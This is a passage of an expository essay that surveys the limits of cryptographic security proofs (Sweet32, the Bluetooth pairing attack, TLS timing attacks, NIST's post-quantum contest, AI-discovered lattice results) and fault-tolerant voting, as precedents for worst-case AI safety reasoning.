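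2. Build a second program, B, whose job is to examine a sealed box. The box accepts blocks and returns blocks, and it contains either the real cipher with a hidden key or a random permutation.
3. B runs A and plays the referee. It tosses a coin, accepts A's pairs of messages and encrypts the left or right ones in counter mode, using the box wherever counter mode calls for the cipher. If A guesses the coin correctly, B answers "real cipher". If A guesses wrongly, B answers "random".
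4. If the box contains the real cipher, A is playing the ordinary game, so it guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε/2.
5. If the box contains a random permutation, A has almost nothing to go on. Imagine first that the box chose every output independently at random. The stream would then be pure noise, the encrypted messages would carry no information, and A would be right exactly half the time. A permutation differs from this only in never giving the same output twice. There are s(s − 1)/2 pairs of blocks, and two independent outputs match with probability 1/2^n, so the difference can raise A's chance of guessing correctly by at most s(s − 1)/2^(n+1).
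6. B therefore says "real cipher" more often when that is the truth, by a margin of at least ε/2 − s(s − 1)/2^(n+1). If no program as fast as B can manage a margin above some tiny number δ, then

ε ≤ 2δ + s(s − 1)/2^n

B takes little more time than A, so a practical attack on counter mode would yield a practical attack on the cipher.

B only has to pass messages to A and read its final guess, so the recipe doesn't depend on how A works. The argument therefore holds for every program that plays the game within the limits on time and data, including programs that use methods nobody has invented. This lets a cryptographer justify a claim about all such attackers without having seen one, whereas a red team can report only on the attacks it tried.

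The argument still depends on observation, because it assumes that the cipher looks random, which nobody has proved of any practical cipher. People believe it because many skilled attackers have tried to refute it and failed, though a single success would be enough. The reduction also saves a great deal of work, because cryptographers can concentrate their attacks on one small cipher. Any confidence they gain in that cipher extends to every scheme whose proof relies on it.

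### How much data one key can protect

The last term of the inequality, s(s − 1)/2^n, is very close to s²/2^n and does not depend on how good the cipher is. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, gave the first bounds of this kind for the most popular ways of using a block cipher, together with attacks that nearly reach them. *New Blockcipher Modes of Operation* (2006) states the bound for counter mode as 0.5s(s − 1)/2^n and notes that it is tight. The factor of a half depends on how advantage is defined, and disappears under the definition used here.

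Modern ciphers such as AES use 128-bit blocks. Encrypting 2^40 blocks (about 16 terabytes) under one key gives an attacker an extra advantage of at most 2^80/2^128 = 2^−48, or about one in 280 trillion. Older ciphers such as Triple-DES and Blowfish use 64-bit blocks. After 2^32 blocks (32 gigabytes), the bound is 2^64/2^64 = 1. An advantage can never exceed 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

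A bound that guarantees nothing does not by itself mean that an attack exists. In this case one does. Much internet traffic used cipher block chaining, or CBC, in which the sender combines each message block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it:

cᵢ = E(mᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁)

Here E is the cipher, ⊕ stands for XOR, and m and c are the message blocks and encrypted blocks. The textbook chapter *Block Ciphers and Modes of Operation* proves CBC secure by the same replacement of a permutation with independent random outputs, at the same cost. If two encrypted blocks cᵢ and cⱼ happen to be equal, the inputs to the cipher must have been equal too, so

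mᵢ ⊕ mⱼ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ cⱼ₋₁

The eavesdropper can see everything on the right-hand side. If he already knows one of the two message blocks, he can calculate the other. Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, calculate that the chance of at least one such match after 2^(n/2) blocks is about 39 percent.

Bhargavan and Leurent turned this into a working attack called Sweet32. A malicious web page makes the victim's browser send millions of requests to a website. Each request contains the secret cookie that keeps the user logged in and a lot of text the attacker can predict. The attacker records the encrypted traffic and waits for an encrypted block of the cookie to match an encrypted block of predictable text. Bhargavan and Leurent expected to need about 785 gigabytes. According to their summary, *Sweet32*, they recovered a cookie protected by Triple-DES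 from 610 gigabytes recorded over 30.5 hours, and a login token protected by Blowfish from 705 gigabytes in 18.6 hours.

None of this surprised theorists. In an evaluation for a Japanese government programme, Rogaway (2011) had described such attacks as a serious concern for ciphers with 64-bit blocks and a minor one for those with 128-bit blocks. Practitioners tended to dismiss the attacks because they required some known text and leaked only a few bits from a huge stream. At the time of the attack, nearly 90 percent of secure web servers still supported Triple-DES, and 1 to 2 percent of secure web connections used it. An international standard described a cipher with n-bit blocks as safe for up to 2^(n/2) blocks, but by then the attacker's chance of a match is 39 percent. With 64-bit blocks, changing the key after 2^16 blocks would have cut that chance to about one in four billion.

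Bhargavan and Leurent observe that software makers tend to keep an old cipher until someone demonstrates an attack on it in ordinary use. Browser makers and the developers of OpenVPN, a widely used program for private connections, began to add protections after such a demonstration. Bellare and colleagues had identified the danger and its size almost two decades earlier, in the first version of their work, so users gained nothing from waiting to see the failure.

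### Bluetooth pairing and a proof about a slightly different protocol

Each year, manufacturers ship about one Bluetooth product for every two people on Earth. When two devices first pair, they have to agree on a secret key by radio, even though a stranger may be reading or altering their messages.

They do this with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. A rule for adding two points produces a third, so a device can add a point to itself many times. Both devices start from the same public point P. One picks a secret number u and sends the other uP, which is P added to itself u times. The other picks a secret number v and sends back vP. Both can now calculate uvP, and they use its x-coordinate as their key. An eavesdropper who sees only uP and vP has no feasible way to calculate the key.

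An intruder who can alter the messages might substitute his own points. In the pairing mode called numeric comparison, each device therefore calculates a six-digit number from the points and two random values, and displays it. The user presses OK if the two numbers match. The designers wanted an intruder to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing this check.

In *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (2009), Lindell gave what he called a "rigorous proof" that Bluetooth's numeric comparison mode is secure under suitable assumptions about the cryptographic functions it uses. He thought the result important because Bluetooth was so popular and people had often found flaws in unproven protocols years after their release.

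Lindell treated the curve as an abstract group, a set of objects that can be added together but have no coordinates. In his version of the protocol, the six-digit number depended on each whole point, whereas in the real standard it depended only on the x-coordinates. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann's *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* showed how to exploit this difference.

1. The intruder intercepts the two points and changes both y-coordinates to zero.
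2. The devices calculate their six-digit numbers from the x-coordinates, which are unchanged. The numbers match and the user presses OK.
3. The altered points no longer lie on the Bluetooth curve. But the formulas for adding points do not contain the constant b, so the devices carry on as if they were using a different curve. On that curve, a point of the form (x, 0) added to itself gives the group's zero element.
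4. Each device adds the point it received to itself as many times as its own secret number requires. If the secret number is even, the result is zero. If it is odd, the result is the altered point.
5. Both secret numbers are even a quarter of the time. The two devices then share the key zero, which the intruder also knows, and he can read everything they send without interfering again.

In the remaining cases the keys differ and the pairing fails. An intruder who also tampers with the devices' final messages can learn from the first device's message which of two possible keys it holds. This raises his success rate to one half, when the designers had aimed for one in a million.

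Every implementation that Biham and Neumann tested was vulnerable, including Android and chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel. A device could have stopped the attack by checking that the point it received satisfied the curve's equation. The specification mentioned that check as one of three optional precautions against an older attack. Most manufacturers had chosen a different one, changing their secret numbers regularly, which does not help against this attack. According to the final version of Biham and Neumann's paper (2019), the affected companies patched their products and the specification has changed.

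The attack did not refute Lindell's theorem. Koblitz and Menezes point out that users of the protocol in his proof would have caught it with probability 0.999999, since changing a y-coordinate would have changed the six-digit numbers. The mistake was a detail missing from the description of the protocol, which could be found only by comparing the proof with the specification, not by checking the mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes think such omissions make proofs that treat a curve as a featureless group especially risky, because a real curve has features that an attacker may use.

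Fischlin and Sanina, in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, found another mismatch. Lindell assumed that devices choose new secret numbers each time they pair, but the standard lets them reuse old ones. They also describe attacks that combine pairing modes. In one, the intruder pairs with one device by numeric comparison and with the other by a mode in which the user types in a six-digit code. He arranges for the code to be the number on the first device's screen. The user types it in and confirms it, which connects both devices to the intruder. A proof about either mode on its own does not rule out this attack.

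Fischlin and Sanina concluded that nobody could prove Bluetooth's whole set of modes secure against an intruder who is present at the first pairing, because such an intruder can succeed. They instead proved a weaker result, that if no intruder interferes when two devices first pair, the keys for their later connections stay secret. Bluetooth users might hope for more, but they can learn from this result that the first pairing is when they are exposed.

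### Attackers who measure time

Even if the description of a protocol is exact, the definition of the attacker may leave out something real attackers can do. In the left-or-right game, the attacker sees only encrypted messages. A real attacker may also learn how long a computer takes to respond, how much power it uses or which error message it returns. Cryptographers call these sources of information side channels.

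Koblitz and Menezes trace a long series of such failures in TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. In 2001 the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS's method of combining CBC encryption with an authentication tag was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. His proof left out padding, the extra bytes that a sender adds to fill the last block. Two years later, other researchers built an attack that exploited the padding. The attacker alters a captured message and sends it on. The recipient rejects it because either the padding or the tag is wrong, and rejecting a wrong tag takes slightly longer. By measuring the delay over many attempts, the attacker can work out part of the original message.

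The designers of TLS changed the protocol in 2006 so that the recipient would check a message's authentication tag whether or not its padding was valid. This left a timing difference that they thought was too small to exploit. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure in a model where an attacker cannot tell why a message was rejected, and warned that their proof might not apply otherwise. In 2013 Paterson and another colleague exploited the timing difference. The 2018 version of TLS dropped this way of using CBC.

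Krawczyk's and Paterson's proofs were both correct, but each attack used information that the attacker in the security definition did not have. Paterson sensibly stated the limits of his theorem and then looked for attacks just beyond them. Krawczyk's assurance about implementations went beyond what he had proved.

Cryptographers have tried to include side channels in the definition of security. One approach requires a scheme to remain secure even if an attacker learns some fraction of the secret key, such as half of its bits. Koblitz and Menezes consider this hopeless, because nobody can guarantee that a real device will leak less than the limit. The leakage depends on how the device is built and how close the attacker can get to it. Schemes that tolerate leakage are also more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit. Practical countermeasures can also create new weaknesses. For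 example, engineers sometimes add dummy steps so that a calculation takes the same time whatever the key is. A fault in a dummy step does not change the answer, so an attacker who can cause faults in the device may be able to identify the dummy steps and use them to learn the key.

The definition can also be wrong about what an attacker wants. The standard definition of a secure digital signature dates from 1984, when people expected to use digital signatures as they used written ones. It requires that nobody can forge another person's signature, but it doesn't rule out claiming another person's signature as one's own, because there seemed to be no reason for anyone to do that. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of an online lottery in which players sign their chosen numbers. Alice wins, but before she collects the money, Bob constructs a key under which her signature also counts as his,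 and claims the prize. Some signature schemes that satisfy the 1984 definition allow this. In 2015 researchers found the same weakness in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, the most popular issuer of website certificates. It would have let an attacker obtain a valid certificate for any website, but the developers fixed it before release.

### Mistakes in the proofs, and in reading them

Mathematicians have also overturned a number of hardness assumptions, which are the third part of a security proof. Errors in the fourth part, the argument itself, are more embarrassing because careful readers could have caught them.

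The first major case was OAEP, a method of preparing messages for public-key encryption that Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994. Most cryptographers believed it came with a proof of security against an attacker who can get other encrypted messages of his choice decrypted. Victor Shoup found a gap in the proof seven years later, when OAEP was already part of emerging standards. The gap did not itself provide a practical attack. James Manger found one on a version of OAEP in 2001, but it used a side channel, either the time a computer took to reject a bad message or the error it reported.

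Other mistakes led directly to attacks. One scheme let a recipient check many signatures at once. In a simple case, the signature s on a message M satisfies s³ = h(M), where h(M) is a publicly computable number derived from M. The recipient multiplies all the signatures together, cubes the result and checks that it equals the product of all the h values. The published proof relied on the unstated assumption that all the messages were different. An attacker can add an unsigned message M′ by replacing s with h(M′)·s and including M′ three times, each with the signature 1. This multiplies both sides of the equation by h(M′)³, so the check still succeeds.

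Koblitz and Menezes list ten major claims whose proofs were wrong, all about protocols of practical importance. Seven of the ten appeared at the field's two most prestigious conferences, and between two and eleven years passed before someone published the error. In another case, the encryption scheme OCB2 appeared in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but researchers did not find practical attacks on it until 2018. Koblitz and Menezes blame the way cryptographers publish, because authors rush to meet conference deadlines and put their proofs in appendices that reviewers do not have to read.

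A computer can check each step of a proof for mistakes in the logic, but this does not establish that the model fits the world. The Bluetooth proof would have passed such a check. Researchers had analysed one option in the 2018 version of TLS by hand and with automated tools before Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron discovered an attack on it in March 2019. The attack could cause a computer to misidentify whom it was communicating with. Drucker and Gueron warned that automated proofs may be incomplete if the underlying model omits an assumption.

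A correct proof can still mislead if people misread what it guarantees. In 2006 Mihir Bellare proved a result about HMAC, a widely used method of confirming who sent a message, and a close relative called NMAC. He concluded that one common version of NMAC was secure against an attacker who made up to about 2^60 queries. But his proof used information that exists mathematically, though nobody could feasibly find it. His guarantee therefore requires the underlying function to resist attackers who have such information, and they are much more powerful. Koblitz and Menezes recalculated the guarantee and got at most 2^30 queries, or about a billion instead of a billion billion, which they consider of little practical value. Bellare replied that specialists had always understood the framework in this way and that he had not expected other readers.

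The reduction that turns an attack on a scheme into a solution to a hard problem can also be so inefficient that the proof guarantees little. If it loses a factor of 2^40, breaking the scheme may be 2^40 times easier than solving the problem. Koblitz and Menezes applied the best available theorems to a well-known generator of random bits, with parameters that people had described as secure. One theorem covered only attackers whose running time was below a large negative number, so it did not guarantee security against any attacker.

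### What proofs are good for

Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to keep using proofs. Writing a proof requires precision, and a finished proof excludes some kinds of attack, so testers can focus on the others. If a designer cannot complete a reduction, the obstacle may point to a real weakness, and changing the protocol can remove both the obstacle and the weakness. Koblitz and Menezes also mention Brian Snow's point that proofs help attackers too, because attackers read the theorems and learn which attacks are not worth trying.

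The cases above support much of this defence. The Sweet32 attack worked at the amount of data where the guarantee runs out. The attacks on TLS used timing information that the models did not include, and the Bluetooth attack would have failed against the protocol that Lindell analysed. Where the theorem was true, attackers had to exploit something it did not cover, and a reader could have seen where to look by comparing the proof with the real system. It is harder to say whether proven schemes fail less often than unproven ones, because that requires a failure rate for each kind, which a list of failures does not provide.

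Designers can also be too quick to remove useful precautions when they have a proof. Krawczyk designed a faster version of an existing method for agreeing on keys and left out a check on the other party's public key, because his proof did not seem to need it. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof contained errors, and some versions of his protocol were open to that attack. Koblitz and Menezes recommend keeping such checks as a safety margin even when no theorem requires them, since the checks may stop an attack that the definition of the adversary left out.

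This record gives some support to Brooks's doubts about proving large AI systems safe. Bluetooth pairing is tiny by comparison, and experts still overlooked a missing coordinate for nine years. But the record does not support putting off proof until someone observes an attack. Cryptographers could reason about attacks that had never happened because they had written down what the attacker could see and do. Writing this down also let other people find what they had left out.

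## Post-quantum cryptography as preparation for an attacker who does not yet exist

Cryptographers have spent years replacing much of the internet's encryption to protect against a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. This is the closest precedent for worst-case alignment because it requires large investments now to stop an attack that has never happened. A quantum computer would store information in physical systems that can be in a combination of many states at once, and it would solve a few mathematical problems in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. Post-quantum cryptography consists of methods that run on ordinary computers but should withstand an attacker who has a quantum one.

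### What Shor's algorithm would do

RSA, one of the two main kinds of public-key cryptography on the internet, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. N usually has more than 600 digits, and the best published methods for ordinary computers are far too slow to factor a number that large.

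In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern.

1. Pick a number a that has no factor in common with N. Calculate a, a², a³ and so on, keeping only the remainder after dividing by N. The remainders eventually reach 1 and then repeat. The number of steps in one cycle is the period, r. If N is 21 and a is 2, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, so r is 6.
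2. If r is even, N divides a^r − 1, which equals (a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1). Unless N happens to divide the second bracket, each bracket shares a factor with N. In the example the brackets are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. If r is odd or the exception occurs, start again with another a.
3. For a real key, the cycle is far too long to list. The quantum computer puts an enormous number of exponents into one combined state, calculates the remainders for all of them in a single pass, and applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform. This makes the possible results that don't fit the period cancel each other out. Measuring what is left gives a number from which an ordinary computer can calculate r.

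A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main kind of public-key cryptography. In Bluetooth pairing, for example, an eavesdropper with a quantum computer who sees the point uP could calculate the secret number u. Ciphers such as AES would be weakened less. Another quantum algorithm would cut the search for a 128-bit key from 2^128 steps to about 2^64, but doubling the key length restores the original margin.

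### Why data sent today is already at risk

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer that can break the encryption exists. In a December 2026 advisory, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries were already recording traffic for this purpose. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda quotes the advisory in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026).

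Defenders must therefore start replacing the old encryption well before a large quantum computer exists. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption will take y years, and the computer is z years away. The last message protected by the old encryption is sent in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If x + y is greater than z, an attacker could read some secrets while they still matter. A hospital that must protect records for 30 years and needs ten years to change its systems should start 40 years before the computer exists.

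Digital signatures are less urgent, because forging a signature in 2040 does not undo a check made in 2026. Valsorda had thought signatures could wait, but after the NSA's advisory he wrote that they too needed replacing now.

### An attacker defined on paper

In December 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, called for designs to replace the vulnerable methods. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2023), quotes the requirements. Each team had to name the security property it was aiming for, such as that nobody could forge a signature. NIST said it would consider attackers who had collected as many as 2^64 genuine signatures. Breaking a design had to take at least as much computation as searching for a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimated at 2^143 elementary operations on an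 ordinary computer or 2^170/D on a quantum one, where D is the longest chain of operations the quantum computer can run in sequence. If D is 2^64, the attacker needs 2^106 operations.

NIST had specified the attacker's goals, what it could observe and its resources, although nobody had ever encountered such an attacker. The theory of quantum computation defines what a quantum computer can do in each step, and Shor had published an algorithm for one. A mathematician can check on paper whether a proposed attack would work.

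A threat can be defined before anyone has observed it, as long as people can say what the attacker would be able to do. Nobody has seen an attack by a large quantum computer, but the threat is unusually well defined. A warning about a future machine that could break any code by unknown means would not help designers, because no argument could establish whether a design would fail against it or survive.

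In August 2026, Daniel Simon's *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* announced an algorithm that would have undermined the mathematics behind most of the new standards. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry soon proved a theorem that posed an obstacle to the algorithm, and said they knew of no repair that meaningfully avoided it. Simon has since revised his draft, and they have not withdrawn their theorem. Mathematicians can settle the dispute even though no existing machine could run the algorithm.

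The definition had gaps. Bernstein complains that NIST never said which operations it was counting, or how to account for an attacker's use of memory. These details can decide whether a design passes. The designers of Kyber, which became NIST's main standard for agreeing on keys, estimated that breaking its smallest version would take 2^151 operations, but said the figure could be off by a factor of 2^16 in either direction. The low end, 2^135, is below NIST's minimum. The definition also limits the attacker's computing resources but not the algorithms the attacker might discover, so designers still have to assume that certain problems are hard.

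### How the designs fared

NIST posted 69 complete submissions in 2017, many of them from leading cryptographers. Bernstein, who helped design several and is a persistent critic of NIST's process, counted how many had been broken by November 2023. He counted a submission as broken if someone had publicly shown that its smallest version was easier to break than 128-bit AES.

Attacks broke 21 designs in the first round, which ended in January 2019 (one passage of the paper says 20, but its list has 21 names). One recovered Edon-K's secret in less than a minute, and another could forge WalnutDSA signatures in under a second. The attack on SRTPI ran faster than the legitimate user's software. More designs were broken after NIST made its first selection.

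| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Chosen by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Unbroken but not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) |

A year of public scrutiny removed many bad designs, but a quarter of the 48 that survived it were broken within five years. The 28 survivors that NIST chose were broken more often than those it passed over. Bernstein calculates that a random choice of 28 would do this badly less than 1% of the time. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may be less secure. He also accepts that NIST's choices may have been broken more often because they attracted more attackers.

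Bernstein's calculation treats each break as an independent event, which he admits is unrealistic. Four of the ten broken choices used similar mathematics and were broken together, and one attack broke two more. The ten breaks therefore came from about six discoveries, too few to support much of a conclusion about NIST's judgment. The overall failure rate is better evidence, and it can only rise as people find new attacks. Bernstein also warns against judging a selection too early, because any list that leaves out designs already known to be broken starts with a perfect record.

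All 33 breaks came from attacks that run on ordinary computers, although the designs were meant to resist quantum ones. This does not show that the surviving designs are safe from quantum attacks. For almost all the submissions, the best known attacks came closer to NIST's limit for ordinary computers than to its limit for quantum ones, so researchers had more to gain by improving the ordinary attacks. There may also be quantum attacks that are too difficult for anyone to have found yet.

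### Whether proofs helped

NIST did not require a proof of security but would consider one. Bernstein found that nobody had measured whether designs with proofs fail less often, though the contest might have been a chance to do so. In 2007, the cryptographer Ivan Damgård argued that design errors usually allow attacks that avoid the underlying hard problem, and that a reduction would rule out such attacks. Bernstein replies that Damgård supported "usually" only with isolated examples.

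To compare the failure rates, one would first have to decide what counts as a proof. Every scheme can be trivially proved to be as secure as itself. Requiring the proof to start from a hard problem would exclude such cases, but someone would then have to decide which problems are hard, and the breaks show that experts often get this wrong.

Two of the successful designs had faulty proofs. Peter Schwabe, a member of both teams, describes the errors in *Some lessons learned from NIST PQC* (2025). The proof for the first version of Kyber assumed that public keys looked completely random. To save space, the designers had rounded off part of each key, and the rounded keys did not look random, so the proof applied to a slightly different scheme. The original proof for the signature scheme SPHINCS+ relied on finding a second input with the same hash as a given one, but in the setting of the proof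 a second input usually did not exist. Neither mistake led to a break, and both schemes became standards after revision. Their underlying assumptions held, whereas SIKE failed because the mathematical problem itself turned out to be easy.

### SIKE and HAWK

SIKE was a method for agreeing on keys that used maps between elliptic curves. Each party followed a secret path from a public starting curve and announced the curve where it ended. Each also announced where its path had sent certain points, so that the other party could complete the calculation. Recovering the path seemed extremely hard, even for a quantum computer.

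The scheme underneath SIKE had gone unbroken for a decade. Schwabe points out that competent people had tried to break it, and that SIKE's designers had shrunk its keys during the contest because a new analysis suggested that the known attacks needed more computation than people had thought. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round. A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Later improvements to the attack recovered a secret from a much larger version in 11 seconds. The attack used the extra points and a theorem from 1997.

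SIKE is a serious warning against relying on the absence of attacks. Experts had come to believe the problem was hard after ten years of failed attempts to solve it, and the known attacks gave no sign of weakness. The security then disappeared in one step, rather than declining gradually as it does when an attack improves by a few percent a year.

The weakness in HAWK came with more warning. HAWK is a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. To break it, an attacker has to recover a hidden transformation between two lattices. NIST had begun a separate contest for more signature schemes, and according to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK was the only lattice scheme among the nine that reached the third round in May 2026. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an additional symmetry in the lattice would let an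 attacker work in about half as many dimensions. They knew of no such symmetry in HAWK, but Mythos Preview, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, found one.

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it in late July. HAWK's developer withdrew the scheme the next day. The reporter Dan Goodin notes that the test used a deliberately weakened version of HAWK, the kind designers provide for attackers to practise on, and that the full version is considerably stronger. But nobody depended on HAWK yet, so its developer had little reason to defend a scheme with a known flaw.

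### The lattice results of November 2026

According to Michael Parekh's *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (2026), NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments have set deadlines that run to 2035 for the switch to post-quantum cryptography. ML-KEM, the standard based on Kyber, is already widely used. By April 2025, the internet company Cloudflare alone was handling more than 100 billion connections a day with it, according to Schwabe. ML-KEM and the main signature standard, ML-DSA, both use lattices.

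ML-KEM hides a secret list of numbers s by publishing a table of numbers A and the result

t = As + e

where e is a list of small random errors and all the arithmetic uses remainders. Without e, anyone could find s with school algebra. With it, each step of the algebra magnifies the errors until they swamp the answer. A large random table would take up too much space, so ML-KEM builds A from k × k square blocks, each with n = 256 rows. One row of a block determines all the others. This saves a great deal of space, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern.

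On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that does exploit it. For a fixed k, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), whereas that of earlier attacks grew exponentially. Ignoring constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the running time of an exponential attack from 2^256 to 2^512, but would raise n^(log n) only from 2^64 to 2^81.

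The constants decide whether this matters in practice. Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of cryptographers. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calculates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best earlier attacks take far fewer and are still far out of reach. The standards also gain strength by increasing k while n stays at 256, so the improvement does not apply to them as it would if n grew. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the repeating pattern.

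The panel expected the attack to improve soon and could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in patterned lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards, and it told organisations to adopt them faster. The panel also wanted the move to the new standards to continue, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources.

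### A threat the public cannot define

Other discoveries caused more alarm that week. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret.

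Outsiders had to guess. Valsorda compared the methods that the NSA wanted removed with those it tolerated, and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are broken or much weaker than people believed. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) collected other clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was broken, though cryptographers can use that word for weaknesses that fall well short of a practical attack. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. No public evidence confirms any of these accounts.

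The quantum threat, which nobody has observed, has been much easier to plan for than a weakness that somebody has found. Almost everyone who has to respond to that weakness knows it is real but not what the attack does, so engineers cannot work out whether a longer key would help or which systems to fix first. Soghoian worries that organisations will rush the change and take important systems down in the process.

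Engineers' one good option is to move to the post-quantum standards, which exist because cryptographers had spent a decade preparing for a different attacker. If Valsorda is right about elliptic curves, organisations that switched early to guard against quantum computers also protected their new traffic from an attack they had not foreseen, because the new methods do not depend on the old mathematics. This supports the security mindset, though the organisations were also lucky that the weakness was in the mathematics they had abandoned.

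### Designing before the attack arrives

Experts submitted 69 designs for a well-defined problem, and nearly half were broken. Starting early was still useful, because none of the 33 broken designs became a standard. Cryptographers found the flaws when a design could still be dropped by withdrawing a document, years before anyone would have had to replace it in billions of devices. If they had waited for a working quantum computer, they would have had to choose among untested designs in a hurry, and SIKE would have looked like a strong candidate.

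LeCun could fairly claim this history as support for his view that safety comes from repeated trial and repair. NIST's contest used trial and error on cryptographic designs instead of aircraft. It worked because attackers could test their ideas against the real design. The attack on SIKE ran on an ordinary computer, and its success was unmistakable because it recovered the secret key. Attackers did not need a quantum computer to find most of the errors. Early work on AI safety can follow this example when a proposed safeguard is specific enough that someone could defeat it and everyone would agree that they had.

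The contest is less encouraging for anyone hoping to get a worst-case design right at the first attempt. NIST assumed a powerful attacker, but the designs still failed because their designers were wrong about which problems are hard to solve. Assuming an even more powerful attacker would not have corrected that mistake.

The review panel advises planning for being wrong, with standards based on more kinds of mathematics, systems whose methods engineers can replace quickly, and hybrids that combine two schemes. In a hybrid, two devices might agree on one key with ML-KEM and another with an elliptic curve, then mix them into a final key that an attacker can learn only by breaking both schemes. A user who had combined SIKE with a sound older method would still have been safe from ordinary computers after the 2022 attack. A hybrid protects users only if at least one scheme holds, and by the end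 of 2026 AI models were finding weaknesses in both the old mathematics and the new.

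## Fault-tolerant design and the assumption that failures are independent

A hybrid of two encryption schemes uses an old idea from computer engineering, building a reliable system from unreliable parts by including extra parts. The number of extra parts needed depends on the fault model, a statement of which components may fail, how many at once, and in what ways.

If a flight computer can fail only by going silent, one spare is enough, because it can take over when the first computer stops. If a failed computer might instead give wrong answers, two computers are too few, because nobody can tell which to believe when they disagree. Three can vote, and the majority is right as long as no more than one has failed. Engineers therefore choose a fault model before deciding how many units a system needs. It needs f + 1 units to survive f silent failures and 2f + 1 to outvote f wrong answers.

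### How a shared cause weakens a vote

Suppose each of three voting computers has a probability p of failing during a flight, and that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. The vote goes wrong if exactly two fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.01, the result is about 0.0003, so three computers that each fail once in 100 flights make a system that fails about once in 3,400 flights.

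Now let a tenth of each computer's failures come from a cause that hits all three at once, such as a power surge or a mistake in their common design. Each computer still fails with probability of about 0.01, but 0.001 of that is shared and only 0.009 is its own. The system fails with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³) ≈ 0.0012

This is four times the earlier figure, even though each computer is as reliable as before. Adding more computers hardly helps. If failures were independent, a majority of five would fail with a probability of about 0.00001, but the shared cause keeps the probability above 0.001 however many computers the engineers add.

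Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event makes several redundant parts fail. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### The Byzantine generals

The calculation also assumes that the working computers all vote on the same information. This assumption can fail because each reading comes from a single instrument, and a damaged instrument can send different values to different computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this as a problem about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors and may do anything.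 The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor.

1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant B is a traitor and tells Lieutenant A that the order was to retreat. A must attack, because he has to obey a loyal commander.
2. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He tells A to attack and B to retreat, and B truthfully reports his order to A. A has received exactly the same messages as before, so he attacks again.
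3. By the same reasoning, B must obey the order he received directly, so he retreats. Two loyal lieutenants have done different things.

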